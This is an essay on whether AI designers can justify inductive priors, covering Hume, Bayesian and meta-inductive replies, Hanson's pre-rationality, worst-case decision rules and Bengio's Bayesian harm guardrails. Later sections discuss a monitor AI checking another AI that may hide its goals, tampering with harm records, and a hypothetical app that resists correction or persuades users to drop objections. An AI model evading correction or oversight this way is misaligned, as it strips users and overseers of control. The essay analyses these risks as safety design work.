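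Whether a simple model is adequate also depends on its purpose. A restaurant could use the Boltzmann model to forecast how many desserts it will sell, and it wouldn't matter that some customers regret ordering them. A health app that used the same model to decide what those customers want would encourage them to keep ordering dessert.

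## Whether designers may pass on what they cannot justify

Designers should drop assumptions that the evidence contradicts, such as the idea that people's mistakes are random. It is less clear what they should do about assumptions that merely lack a non-circular argument, such as the expectation that future cases will resemble past ones. Philosophers since Hume have looked for an acceptable basis for these assumptions, and their answers have quite different implications for designers.

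### Attempts to show that induction works

The most ambitious replies try to supply the argument that Hume said was missing. David Armstrong, Laurence BonJour and John Foster start from the idea that a striking regularity needs an explanation. If a coin keeps landing heads, the best explanation is that something about the coin makes it do so, and this will affect future tosses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the objection that a law covering only the tosses seen so far might explain them equally well. Foster answers that a law with a time limit would be more mysterious, but this is itself a preference between explanations that fit the same data.

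Donald Williams, and later David Stove, used the mathematics of sampling to argue that any particular large sample probably matches its population closely, because most large samples do. But a method that is usually right can still probably be wrong about a particular sample. Suppose a factory fills 999 urns in every 1,000 with equal numbers of black and white balls, and fills the remaining one with 90 per cent black balls. Someone picks an urn at random and draws ten balls, replacing each, and nine are black. The odds are still about 25 to 1 that the urn is evenly filled. We can work this out only because we know how common each type of urn is, and that knowledge acts as a prior, which the argument was supposed to do without.

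### Sound relative to a prior

Many Bayesians no longer expect to find such an argument. In his chapter on Solomonoff induction, Sterkenburg describes a "Bayesian establishment view" on which induction has only a conditional justification. Colin Howson, one of its main defenders, compares probability to logic, which determines what follows from premises but not which premises to accept. He thinks inductive reasoning is "justified to the extent that it is sound, given appropriate premises". The prior supplies those premises. Simon Huttegger also defends a conditional justification, but unlike Howson, he treats the usual rule for updating on evidence as a core principle of Bayesianism.

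This view gives designers the clear task of stating the prior so that other people can see what the system's conclusions depend on. But the test is too easy to pass. All three people who predicted the oatmeal pass it, including the one who became more confident of a bad bowl after two tasty ones. A patient who asks why a program rated them low priority won't learn much from being told that the rating follows from the program's prior. Wesley Salmon made a similar complaint about philosophers who base induction on postulates, as Bertrand Russell did with a list of five. Salmon wrote that scientific method becomes "a matter of faith" if nobody can justify the postulates.

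Supporters trace the conditional view to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. Sterkenburg notes that de Canson (2025) disputes both this history and the claim that a conditional justification succeeds.

### Justified one subject at a time

John Norton regards appeals to simplicity as stand-ins for facts about a domain, and he takes a similar view of induction as a whole. On his "material" theory, each inductive inference depends on particular facts, and no general rule justifies it. Someone who has been under 40 on every birthday so far shouldn't expect to be under 40 on all the rest. A chemist can measure the melting point of one sample of pure copper and generalize to all copper, because chemists know that pure elements melt at fixed temperatures. They could infer much less about other waxes from one sample of wax.

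If Norton is right, Hume's circle disappears, because no single principle of uniformity has to support itself. But the fact about pure elements also came from induction, which relied on further facts, and so on. Norton thinks this regress ends harmlessly. Samir Okasha suggests that an infinite regress may be less bad than a vicious circle, while Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn think it still leads to scepticism. Other critics doubt that anyone can reason inductively without general rules. Okasha offers Bayesian updating as an example, but every Bayesian inference uses the same rule for updating.

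Sterkenburg and Grünwald apply a local view to machine learning. They argue that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of candidate rules that somebody has chosen. The algorithm's task is to do as well as possible with the model it is given, and learning theory can show that some algorithms do this better than others. For instance, cross-validation chooses the candidate that does best on held-out data, while "anti-cross-validation" would choose the one that does worst. Cross-validation has a guarantee relative to the model and anti-cross-validation doesn't, even though the no-free-lunch theorem seems to imply that they are equally good.

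This divides the work of justification sensibly. The people who write the algorithm can defend it with mathematics, and the people who apply it to hospital patients have to defend the model with facts about those patients, without help from the guarantee. The division is harder to apply to a large neural network, since much of the network's bias comes from architecture and training, and perhaps nobody has written down the model that needs defending.

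### Competing with the alternatives

Hans Reichenbach proposed showing that induction will succeed if any method can, without claiming that it will succeed. According to Sterkenburg, Reichenbach's argument was unconvincing, but Schurz has developed a stronger version called meta-induction. A meta-inductivist records how well every accessible method has predicted and combines their forecasts, giving more weight to the more successful methods.

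The regret bound for mixtures shows how this can work. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90 per cent probability that the last pattern will continue, and another gives 10 per cent. The meta-inductivist starts by giving them equal weight, then after each outcome multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability it gave to that outcome. After the pattern continues ten times, the first forecaster has about 3.5 billion times the weight of the second. Whatever happens, the meta-inductivist's total log loss will never exceed that of the better forecaster by more than 1 bit. This guarantee covers the future as well as the past without assuming that they are alike, so it avoids Hume's circle.

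But the meta-inductivist is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the best method in the pool. If the ten continuations are followed by ten breaks, both forecasters and the meta-inductivist will each have lost about 34.7 bits, while someone who said "50 per cent" every time would have lost only 20. If the pool had included this third forecaster with equal weight, the meta-inductivist would have lost at most 21.6 bits.

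A designer can add only the methods they have thought of and have the resources to run. Putnam's diagonal argument also shows that no computable forecaster can compete with every computable method. The guarantee covers only forecasts, and an agent that acts may never find out how well a different policy would have done, as the dogmatic prior showed. Still, for prediction, this approach is the best reply to Hume that a designer can build into a system, because it replaces some trust in one assumption with a record of how several have performed.

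### Examining an assumption with itself

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that some principles are "hinges" on which inquiry turns and need no supporting argument. Crispin Wright has developed this into the view that people are entitled to rely on the uniformity of nature even if they can't argue for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), but doesn't want to exempt anything from questioning.

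Yudkowsky treats "should I trust Occam's razor?" as an ordinary question, to be answered by asking how well the razor has worked and whether the universe looks like a place where it would work. Anyone who answers is already using Occam's razor, but no neutral mind is available to answer instead. Even someone who decided to trust a computer program would make that decision with their own brain. Yudkowsky therefore distinguishes an assumption that people may not examine from one that they keep examining with all their intelligence, even though their intelligence depends on it.

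This doesn't make every circular justification acceptable. Suppose a sheet of paper states that everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Nothing about how those claims came to be written would explain why they were true. For human reasoning, we have at least a plausible explanation, which is that natural selection would have removed creatures that reasoned very badly.

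However, someone who always expects patterns to reverse can also judge that assumption by its own standards, and it will pass. Yudkowsky grants that most randomly generated minds might settle into a consistent set of false beliefs, but replies that evolution did not generate ours at random. That answer is only partial, since selection can't create a leaning that was absent from the starting population, as Ebtekar and colleagues showed with their creatures.

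David Papineau defends inductive arguments for induction but says that they are "not supposed to do very much". They check whether our beliefs are consistent, and a method could fail this check if its own record counted against it. An AI system could run the same check. But its assumptions came from a designer or a training process rather than directly from evolution, so a system that examined its own reasoning would have to check whether their origin gives any reason to think that they are true.

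### A prior chosen by coin toss

The economist Robin Hanson turned this question into a formal condition. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, imagines an earlier version of each reasoner, a "pre-agent" that doesn't yet know which prior it will receive. The pre-agent has a "pre-prior", q, which covers both what the world is like and which priors people end up with. Hanson calls a reasoner pre-rational if, for every event E and every way of assigning priors,

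q(E | everyone's priors) = the reasoner's own prior for E

A pre-agent that learned which priors everyone had been given would treat its own prior as evidence and adopt exactly the beliefs in it.

Wei Dai tested this condition with an AI whose programmer chooses its prior by tossing a coin. Suppose the AI will have to predict a second, unrelated coin. If the programmer's coin lands heads, the AI gets an "optimistic" prior, which gives the second coin a 60 per cent chance of heads. If it lands tails, the AI gets a "pessimistic" prior, which gives 40 per cent. Pre-rationality requires

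q(second coin lands heads | optimistic prior) = 0.6

q(second coin lands heads | pessimistic prior) = 0.4

Both can be true only if the programmer's toss carries information about the second coin. But the coins are unrelated, so the two probabilities must be equal. No pre-prior can satisfy the condition, so an AI cannot be pre-rational if it believes its programmer's account.

Hanson's own examples are about people, such as two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite, which they attribute to different priors. Hanson proves that their priors must agree about the universe's size if each thinks the priors could just as easily have been swapped, whatever that size is. To keep disagreeing, each must believe that their own prior tracks the truth and that the other's doesn't, except where it happens to follow their own. Genetic inheritance is no reason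 to believe this, because a gene for optimism is no more likely to go to the sister whose situation warrants it. Nor can one astronomer claim to be better at extracting information from the culture they grew up in, because Hanson counts that as a difference in information rather than in priors.

Hanson's argument gives the AI a good reason to doubt its 60 per cent once it knows about the coin. The AI is like a person who is convinced that fleas sing, and who then discovers that an experimenter has altered their brain to give them odd beliefs. It would seem irrational to keep the belief unchanged after learning this.

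But the condition doesn't supply a replacement prior. It is satisfied if both possible AIs have the same prior, whether 40, 50 or 60 per cent. On the optimistic AI's prior, the chance of heads is 60 per cent however the programmer's toss came out, and the pessimistic AI would have been wrong. This breaks no law of probability. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with the AI's position, but also with Wei Dai's complaint that the AI gets no guidance on how to change it.

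Wei Dai suggests one way out in *Reflections on Pre-Rationality*. The two possible AIs mirror each other, so each can infer that if it moved to 50 per cent, the other would have done the same. The optimistic AI estimates that this would raise its own expected log loss by about 0.03 bits and lower the pessimistic AI's by about 0.09. But only one of the two AIs exists, so it would be accepting a real increase in exchange for a hypothetical reduction. The solution also depends on symmetry. If the programmer had chosen between 60 and 90 per cent, nothing would single out one compromise. Averaging the probabilities gives 75 per cent, while averaging the logarithms of the odds gives about 79.

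*Hansonian Pre-Rationality* describes a more realistic case, in which a drunk programmer sets an AI's "optimism" somewhere between −100 and +100 by hitting keys at random. The AI learns to predict most things accurately, but its bias still affects its views about whatever it doesn't know. This AI could compare its old forecasts with what happened and correct for any optimism it found. A commenter on *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* applies the same reasoning to people, arguing that someone whose forecasts are already well calibrated learns nothing useful from discovering a gene for optimism. But this correction works only for questions whose answers the AI later learns. If it must judge a danger that has never occurred, it has no forecasts of that kind to check.

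### Objections to Hanson's argument

Wei Dai objects that the same argument could apply to values. Chance also affects what people value, so if they should give up beliefs they hold by accident, perhaps they should give up accidental values too, until everyone wants much the same things. Hanson replies that beliefs are about the world and shouldn't change when only the believer changes, whereas values are about the person who holds them. This distinction is reasonable for people but less clear for a system that infers what its users want, because its assumptions about which of their choices are mistakes combine beliefs with value judgements.

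Another objection is that pre-agents don't exist. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* asks why a condition on an imaginary earlier self should matter to a reasoner that has never had a pre-prior. It also attributes to Yudkowsky the opposing view that every chain of justification has to stop somewhere, so finding some bias in the process that produced a prior isn't automatically a reason to abandon that prior.

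The post gives an example that favours Hanson. Cosmic rays sometimes change a robot's stored beliefs, and its designers programmed it to restore them when it finds evidence of damage. That is clearly good design, and it makes a belief's origin a reason to revise it. But the robot has an undamaged state to return to, unlike the AI with the coin-toss prior.

The argument is more useful to the programmer than to the AI. A programmer who knows the coins are unrelated has no reason to let one determine a system's assumptions about the other. Developers similarly let something irrelevant influence a model when they train it from random starting weights. If two credit models rate the same borrower differently only because of their random starts, the developer knows the difference has nothing to do with whether that person will repay, and shouldn't let it decide the loan.

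### Choosing an epistemology for an AI

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats a system's epistemology as something its designers must choose, along with its goals and its way of making decisions. *Superintelligence 25*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, describes this as choosing the AI's priors and its anthropic principles, which are rules for reasoning from the fact that one exists as an observer. One participant questioned how much this choice matters, since many organisms thrive with very poor models of the world. But those organisms live in surroundings where their errors do little harm, and a very capable system might not stay in such surroundings.

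Pruss (2026), in *Algorithmic priors and human nature*, proposes a way to choose the language for a prior like Solomonoff's. Ideally the language would match nature's real divisions, but people do not know what that language is. Pruss adds that discovering those divisions is one of the main purposes of science, so people would have to do much of the work of science before they could use a prior that depended on them.

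The current language of science doesn't always work either. It suits ordinary research, but a revolutionary theory often needs new concepts, and describing it in the old ones makes it look longer and less plausible than it is. Pruss therefore recommends a language that fits human nature, which in practice means starting from ordinary human speech. He gives two reasons to expect this to lead to the truth: human nature may require us to trust it to some extent, and a good God who loves the truth may have created human nature.

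The theological reason will persuade only people who share the belief. Trust in human nature is harder to dismiss because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, designers have to start from their own ways of thinking. Hanson also allows that a prior based on attitudes common to the whole species may be acceptable, though not one based on an individual's inherited quirks. A commenter replied that the species average might be no better than anyone's own prior, and shared human habits can be wrong. Adults, for example, are slow to notice when an effect needs several causes together. But when an assumption is stated in familiar concepts, the people it affects can understand it and argue with it.

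### Whether an assumption is also a value judgement

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argued in 2024 that learning algorithms can't be free of values, even in principle. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, sets out the argument before criticizing it. Data alone never determine a conclusion, so scientists and algorithms both need "canons" of inference, such as simplicity or agreement with accepted theories. People who want science to be value-free accept these canons because the canons seem to concern only truth. Johnson denies that anyone can cleanly separate them from social and political values.

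One reason is that people have to justify their choice of canons. In an example Johnson takes from the philosopher Helen Longino, feminist philosophers of science have favoured novel theories because older ones helped to make gender invisible. Preferring theories that agree with accepted ones keeps gender invisible, so Longino argues that this choice has a political side too. Johnson also argues that a canon can itself contain a social value. For example, the makers of a sleeping drug simplified their trials by assuming that male metabolism was the standard case, and as a result women took doses that were too high.

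A separate argument is that the data can't show how much certainty is enough, because that depends on the consequences of mistakes. A program that detects human shapes needs to be far more reliable in a self-driving car, where it prevents collisions, than in an office, where it turns on the lights.

Sterkenburg agrees that value judgements are inevitable in the design of learning algorithms, but thinks Johnson reaches this conclusion too quickly. An algorithm doesn't hold values, so he takes the claim to be about its designers' choices. Drawing on work by Zina Ward, he notes that values help to cause these choices, since someone had to decide that the project was worth doing, and that the choices affect things people care about. Both points are obviously true of nearly all machine learning, and we learn little from them. He asks instead whether values provide the reasons for a choice. Even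 then, the reason that motivates someone may differ from the reason that justifies what they do. A politician who owns a nursing-home company might vote to expand care for the elderly to make money, even though the need for care justifies the vote.

Designers often have reasons based on accuracy for their assumptions. The penalty for complexity described earlier can narrow a learner's error margin, which is a reason to use it whatever one's politics. But the same formula contains δ, the risk of failure that the designer will accept, and no theorem sets its value. The sleeping drug case also involved both accuracy and human choice. Better data would have shown that the assumption about metabolism was false, but whether anyone looked for those data depended on whose health the researchers thought to check.

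Designers make value judgements when they decide which errors matter, how much risk to accept and who will bear it. They can't settle those questions by pointing out that every learner has to assume something. The need for an inductive assumption does not by itself make the assumption a value judgement.

### Starting from an assumption, acting on it and fixing it in place

An AI system may start from a statistical assumption its designers cannot justify. It has to start from some assumption, and the alternatives also lack a non-circular proof, so lacking one can't disqualify an assumption. This doesn't excuse an assumption that conflicts with evidence, or one that designers hold only because of an accident they could have prevented.

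Acting on the assumption needs a further defence, which depends on the stakes. Suppose two reasonable priors put the probability that an unfamiliar shape is a person at one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. In the office, wrongly leaving the light off might be twice as bad as wrongly turning it on. The program should then turn it on only if the probability of a person is above one in three, so both priors leave it off. In the car, hitting a person might be 10,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, so the car should brake if the probability is above about one in 10,000. It brakes under the first prior and drives on under the second. The choice of prior now determines whether someone in the road gets hurt, and that person didn't make the choice. The designer could have made the car slow down when the priors disagreed, so it isn't enough to reply that every prior lacks an ultimate justification.

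Making a system unable to revise an assumption is the hardest choice to defend. If a hypothesis starts with a probability of one in a billion, nine independent observations, each ten times as likely if it is true as if it is false, will bring it to about even odds. If it starts at zero, no evidence can raise it. A designer who can't show that an assumption is true has no grounds for this degree of certainty. Yudkowsky's defence of circular reasoning doesn't justify it either, because that defence depends on the assumption staying open to examination.

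Designers have reasons to limit how freely a system revises itself. An AI with a badly set optimism parameter would use that same parameter to judge any proposed change. Designers might also worry that a system would conclude it should stop treating people's objections as evidence. They can require human approval for such changes, which leaves the assumption open to correction.

Only people can correct some assumptions. A record of what someone ate doesn't show which desserts were lapses, so a health app's users have to be able to point them out and have the app changed.

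## Ways to depend less on an unjustified assumption

Designers can test part of some assumptions, such as faithfulness. When they can't test an assumption, they can still reduce how much depends on it. Every known way of doing this has drawbacks and requires some assumption of its own.

### Reporting a range and choosing by regret

Economists call a quantity partially identified when the data and credible assumptions narrow it to a range but not a single value. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, distinguishes this problem from the imprecision of small samples. A larger sample reduces imprecision, but it doesn't help if that kind of data lacks the necessary information.

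Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same illness. Doctors gave treatment A to 700 of them, and 420 recovered (60 per cent). They gave treatment B to the other 300, and 270 recovered (90 per cent). Nobody knows how the first group would have done on B, or the second on A.

Researchers usually assume that such outcomes are "missing at random", which here means that the two groups would have responded equally well to the same treatment. Under this assumption B looks much better, but the doctors may have given B to the healthiest patients.

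The hospital can calculate limits on each treatment's recovery rate without this assumption. If everyone had received A, the same 420 people would have recovered, along with anywhere from none to all of the 300 who received B. The recovery rate for A is therefore between 42 and 72 per cent. For B, the 270 known recoveries and 700 unknown outcomes give a range of 27 to 97 per cent.

These ranges overlap, so the hospital needs a rule for choosing. Under the maximin rule, it picks the option with the best worst case. Under the minimax-regret rule, it picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between the recovery rate the hospital achieves and the rate under the better treatment.

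| Choice | Lowest possible recovery rate | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets A | 42% | 97 − 42 = 55 points |
| Everyone gets B | 27% | 72 − 27 = 45 points |
| 45% get A and 55% get B | 34% | 25 points |

Maximin favours A. Minimax regret favours B if everyone must have the same treatment, but it favours a split if the hospital can use both. Manski gives the formula for the split, in which L and U are the lower and upper limits for each treatment:

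share given B = (U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)] = 55 / (55 + 45) = 55%

If the hospital assigns treatments at random and the patients keep to them, the missing outcomes really will be missing at random, and the hospital can soon find out which treatment is better. The drawback is that about half the patients will get the worse treatment.

The hospital could also make a weaker assumption, such as that the two groups' recovery rates on the same treatment would differ by at most 20 percentage points. The range for A then narrows to 54–66 per cent and the range for B to 76–97 per cent, so B is better. Any limit below 30 points also makes B better. The hospital can choose B without believing that the outcomes are missing at random, but someone who knows how the doctors chose treatments has to defend the limit.

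Without such an assumption, the range can be too wide to use. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) gives the example of a May 2024 poll in which 54.4 per cent of respondents supported Donald Trump. Fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people contacted had responded, so his support among everyone could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent.

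Many scientists would deal with this uncertainty by picking the simplest hypothesis that fits. Manski knows of no serious reason to think that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. He asks instead whether choosing them leads to good decisions, which he thinks philosophers of science have not addressed. Sterkenburg's argument for penalizing complexity partly answers this question, because the penalty can reduce errors caused by limited data. It doesn't help the hospital, because no sample of its records contains the missing outcomes. "Missing at random" is the simplest assumption available there, and it could be badly wrong.

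Dominitz and Manski report that machine-learning researchers usually make this assumption too, and that they found no published machine-learning work that used weaker assumptions to get a range. A more capable system would still need an assumption, because it would not have the missing outcomes either.

Partial identification also relies on assumptions. The hospital has to assume that future patients will resemble past ones, and it can protect itself only against possibilities that somebody has listed. If B has a side effect that appears after ten years, a range for recovery rates won't reflect it. Decision theorists disagree about which rule to use, and in this example the choice of rule changes which treatment the hospital chooses.

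### Acting on the worst of several priors

A single prior can hide how little someone knows. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* (Halpern, 2006) uses the example of a coin toss. Someone who knows the coin is fair can reasonably give heads a probability of 1/2. Someone who knows nothing about the coin might also say 1/2, because they have no reason to favour either side. The second person could express their ignorance better with a set of priors, in which the probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1.

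A system can use such a set of priors by choosing the action with the best worst case across them. For the self-driving car, two reasonable priors gave a probability of one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 that a shape in the road was a person. If needless braking counts as 1 unit of harm and hitting a person as 10,000, driving on has an expected harm of 10 units under the first prior and 0.1 under the second. Braking causes at most 1 unit under either prior, so the car brakes, and the designer doesn't have to decide which prior is right.

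Maximin may make the car brake far too often. If the second prior is right, the car will brake for about 100,000 harmless shapes for every person it avoids. If the designer puts every probability from 0 to 1 in the set, the car will brake for shadows. Maximin also cannot rank the actions if the set includes a disaster that none of them can prevent, because every action then has the same worst case. Minimax regret avoids this problem because every action has zero regret when nothing would have helped.

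Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed largely by Vanessa Kosoy, applies worst-case reasoning to agents that learn. Diffractor and Kosoy present it as a solution to the problem of priors that exclude the truth in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) why this problem is hard to avoid. An agent is part of the world it is trying to describe, but it has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so it is more complex than any of them and is "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space".

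An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe only part of the world. For example, it might specify that every second digit in a sequence is 0 and leave the others open. It represents a set of probability distributions, one for each way of filling the gaps, and the agent judges each action by its worst expected result across that set. The agent can still assign ordinary probabilities to several such hypotheses when it has grounds to.

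A variant of a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg shows that updating a set of priors is harder than updating a single prior. A bag contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins a prize. If not, the agent learns this and can bet on red or black for the same prize.

Before the draw, betting on black is the plan with the better worst case, because 60 of the 90 balls are certain to be black or yellow, while as few as 30 might be red or yellow. If the agent then learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates each prior separately, the worst case for black becomes a zero chance of winning, since there may be no black balls. The worst case for red is a 1/3 chance, if all 60 other balls are black. The agent therefore switches to red, even though it knew in advance that it might learn this.

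*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains how the infra-Bayesian update prevents this. The agent records the value of outcomes that didn't happen. Here, under each prior, it adds the original chance of a yellow ball to the original chance of the colour it is betting on. The comparison is then the same as before the draw, so the agent still bets on black.

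Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning program, for simple decisions with a limited number of outcomes. The program had lower worst-case regret than standard agents in an environment where it had no basis for a prior. Since they designed it to do well in the worst case, the result mainly confirms that the method works as intended.

A designer still has to choose the set of priors. A set that is too small may exclude the truth, and one that is too large may leave the system doing almost nothing useful. Bradley, in a thesis on scientific uncertainty, defends using sets of probabilities but reaches "largely negative" conclusions about making decisions with them.

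### Caution from a Bayesian posterior

Data can help to decide which theories a cautious system should take seriously. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee of wise people with different theories about the world. One of them is right, but nobody knows who. Listening only to the most worried member would be safe, but a member with an absurd theory could then block everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore take account of each theory's posterior, its probability after the data. Suppose three theories give these estimates for a proposed action:

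| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 9% | 30% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 4.5 per cent. A system that blocked actions when this average was above 10 per cent would allow this one.

If the data are i.i.d., Bengio and colleagues propose using the theory with the largest product, which here is theory 2, with a 30 per cent probability of harm. They prove that once there are enough data,

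P(harm | true theory) ≤ P(harm | theory with the largest product)

With enough data, the true theory has a higher posterior than any other. If another theory still has a larger product of posterior and probability of harm, it must give a higher probability of harm than the true theory does. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

An agent's data are rarely i.i.d., because its actions affect what it sees next. The true theory's posterior might then never approach 100 per cent, but it is unlikely to collapse. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δ times the theory's prior. It follows that, with the same probability,

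P(harm | true theory) ≤ largest product / (δ × prior of the true theory)

If δ is 5 per cent and the true theory's prior was 10 per cent, this limit is 0.027/0.005 = 5.4, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

A better bound uses a shortlist of theories. The system ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and the theories above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory always stays on the list with probability at least 1 − δ. While it is on the list, the highest estimate of the probability of harm from the listed theories is at least as high as the true probability.

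With the same figures, α must be below 0.005. All three theories are then on the list, and the system has to treat the probability of harm as 90 per cent. Raising α to 0.05 would remove theory 3 and reduce the estimate to 30 per cent, but the theorem would guarantee that estimate with a probability of less than 1/2.

All these bounds require the true theory to have some prior weight, and without i.i.d. data, how much weight it has also matters. If the true theory is a 300-bit program under a Solomonoff prior, α has to be below 10⁻⁹¹, so the list may include theories that almost nobody would take seriously. The designer can't calculate the right α without assuming something about the prior weight of a theory they haven't identified.

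Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated agent that repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown rewards. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the run. The shortlist method blocked almost everything when α was low, so there were few explosions but little reward. It rarely blocked anything when α was high, and explosions were common. At intermediate settings, it did about as well as the simple average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse. The true theory was always among the agent's hypotheses, with a prior of about one in 1,000, so a real system could easily face a harder problem.

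A low α has one important advantage. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when somebody records harm. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the two theories. A low enough α keeps both on the list, so a system could still avoid tampering with the records if tampering counts as harm under the first theory.

Yoshua Bengio and others have since made this kind of guardrail part of a proposed system called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests using it to check another AI's proposed actions and block those that exceed a harm threshold. The paper acknowledges that this may not guarantee safety, especially if the other AI hides its goals.

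Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how they would train the predictor. Its data would distinguish "this author wrote that the Earth is flat" from "the Earth is flat", so it could learn from the first without accepting the second. Training would never reward it for the effects its predictions have on the world. The main theorem is

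probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Before training favours some predictors over others, some share of the predictors at each level of training error is dangerous. R is the largest such share, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply it. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, but they have not measured either.

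The argument for accuracy requires the predictor's hypotheses to include a correct model of the world, and the suggested prior favours short descriptions. The theorem defines safety relative to the Bayesian posterior rather than the truth, so it gives no protection against a bad prior. If the argument about malign priors is right, the posterior could favour simulators with their own aims, and a predictor that matched it perfectly would still count as honest.

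### Borrowing human priors

Developers could also try to replace a network's accidental assumptions with human ones. Paul Christiano proposed a method for this called "learning the prior". *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains a simplified version, which aims to produce the answers a person would give if they had learned from all the system's data.

Suppose developers want to find cows in photographs of beaches, but their million labelled photographs come from farms, where most cows stand on grass. An ordinary network might learn to identify cows by the green background. With Christiano's method, the developers instead search for the best set of written notes on how to recognize a cow.

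People first judge how plausible different notes are. They then look at individual farm photographs and estimate the probability that each contains a cow, assuming that the notes are true. Nobody could do this for a million photographs, so networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgement. The developers look for the notes with the highest score:

score = log(prior probability of the notes) + sum of log(probability given to each correct label)

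This is Bayesian updating with a human prior. People then use the chosen notes to label a random sample of the beach photographs, and a network learns from those labels to label the rest. The network only has to label photographs like the ones it trained on, so people's judgement determines how what was learned from the farm photographs applies to the beach photographs.

If "look for the shape of a cow" and "look for a green background" fit the farm photographs equally well, the human prior decides between them. But suppose that notes about shape give the correct labels an average probability of 95 per cent, and notes about backgrounds give them 96 per cent. Over 1,000 photographs, that difference would favour the background notes by about 35,000 to 1, enough to outweigh a human prior of 1,000 to 1 against them. The developers therefore also need data that don't strongly favour the shortcut.

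One objection is that people can't justify their own priors either. Even the species-wide priors that Hanson's argument might allow can be wrong, and a system that borrowed them could make the same mistakes. But people can read and argue about written notes, which they can't easily do with a network's starting weights.

That advantage disappears if nobody can read the notes. The notes may have to contain as much information as a large network to compete with it. *Notes on Learning the Prior* identifies the central issue as how to represent them. Other AI systems could summarize the notes or debate them in front of a human judge, but the developers would then have to trust those systems.

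Checking a sample of the answers helps, but it can miss rare failures. If a system gives a disastrous answer once in 10,000 questions, a test of 1,000 questions has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem. *Imitative Generalisation* describes its method as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

### Asking people and accepting correction

A system that is unsure what someone wants can ask them. Suppose a household assistant estimates a 60 per cent chance that someone wants their morning coffee and a 40 per cent chance that they want to quit. Making coffee is worth 1 point if they want it and −1 if they want to quit, and hiding the coffee has the opposite values. If the assistant doesn't ask, its best option is to make coffee, which has an expected value of 0.2 points. If it asks, and answers are accurate 90 per cent of the time, the expected value rises to 0.8. Asking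 is therefore worthwhile unless the interruption reduces the value by more than 0.6 points.

Now suppose the assistant is 95 per cent sure that the person wants coffee. If the person said they wished to quit, the assistant would still be 68 per cent sure that they want it. No answer would change what the assistant does, so it stops asking.

This is reasonable if the assistant's confidence is justified, but a wrong model of human error can make it just as confident. In the dessert example, a Boltzmann learner concluded after ten evenings, at odds of 4,096 to 1, that someone preferred a dessert they always regretted. Suppose the person then tells their health app to stop recommending dessert, and the app treats this objection as ten times as likely from someone who would rather abstain as from someone who prefers dessert. The odds fall only to about 410 to 1, so the app keeps recommending dessert.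 It would take four independent objections of this strength for the odds to favor abstaining.

After 100 evenings with 80 desserts, it would take 37 objections to correct the app. The app becomes harder to correct as it collects more data, because it counts each repetition of a habit as new evidence of what the person wants. If none of its hypotheses allowed for someone who would rather skip dessert, no number of objections would be enough.

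Designers can limit this by giving some prior weight to the possibility that their model of the person is wrong. Suppose the app starts with a 1 per cent probability that the person takes dessert on 80 per cent of evenings out of habit, whatever they want. It splits that 1 per cent equally between the person preferring dessert and preferring to abstain. The habit predicts the evenings as well as a real preference for dessert does, so observing more evenings can't rule it out. The odds that the person prefers dessert therefore never rise much above 100 to 1, and three objections can reverse them, even after many years of data.

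The app's conclusions are then easier to change, including by someone who is joking or briefly annoyed. The app still needs a normative assumption about when people's statements reveal what they want. The designer also has to think of habit as a possible explanation, and the app may need another hypothesis if the person eats dessert to please a relative.

A simpler safeguard is to make the app stop when told to, regardless of its estimate of what the person wants. A mistaken instruction will then sometimes stop it from doing something useful. This does little harm when the app is recommending desserts, but stopping a medical device or a moving car could be dangerous, so designers need to decide in advance what a safe stop would be.

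This rule doesn't depend on the app's model of human error, but people must know when to object. An app that hid how much dessert someone was eating, or persuaded them to withdraw their objections, could follow the rule and still avoid correction. Users therefore need a record of what the app has concluded about them and a way to change it that the app doesn't control.
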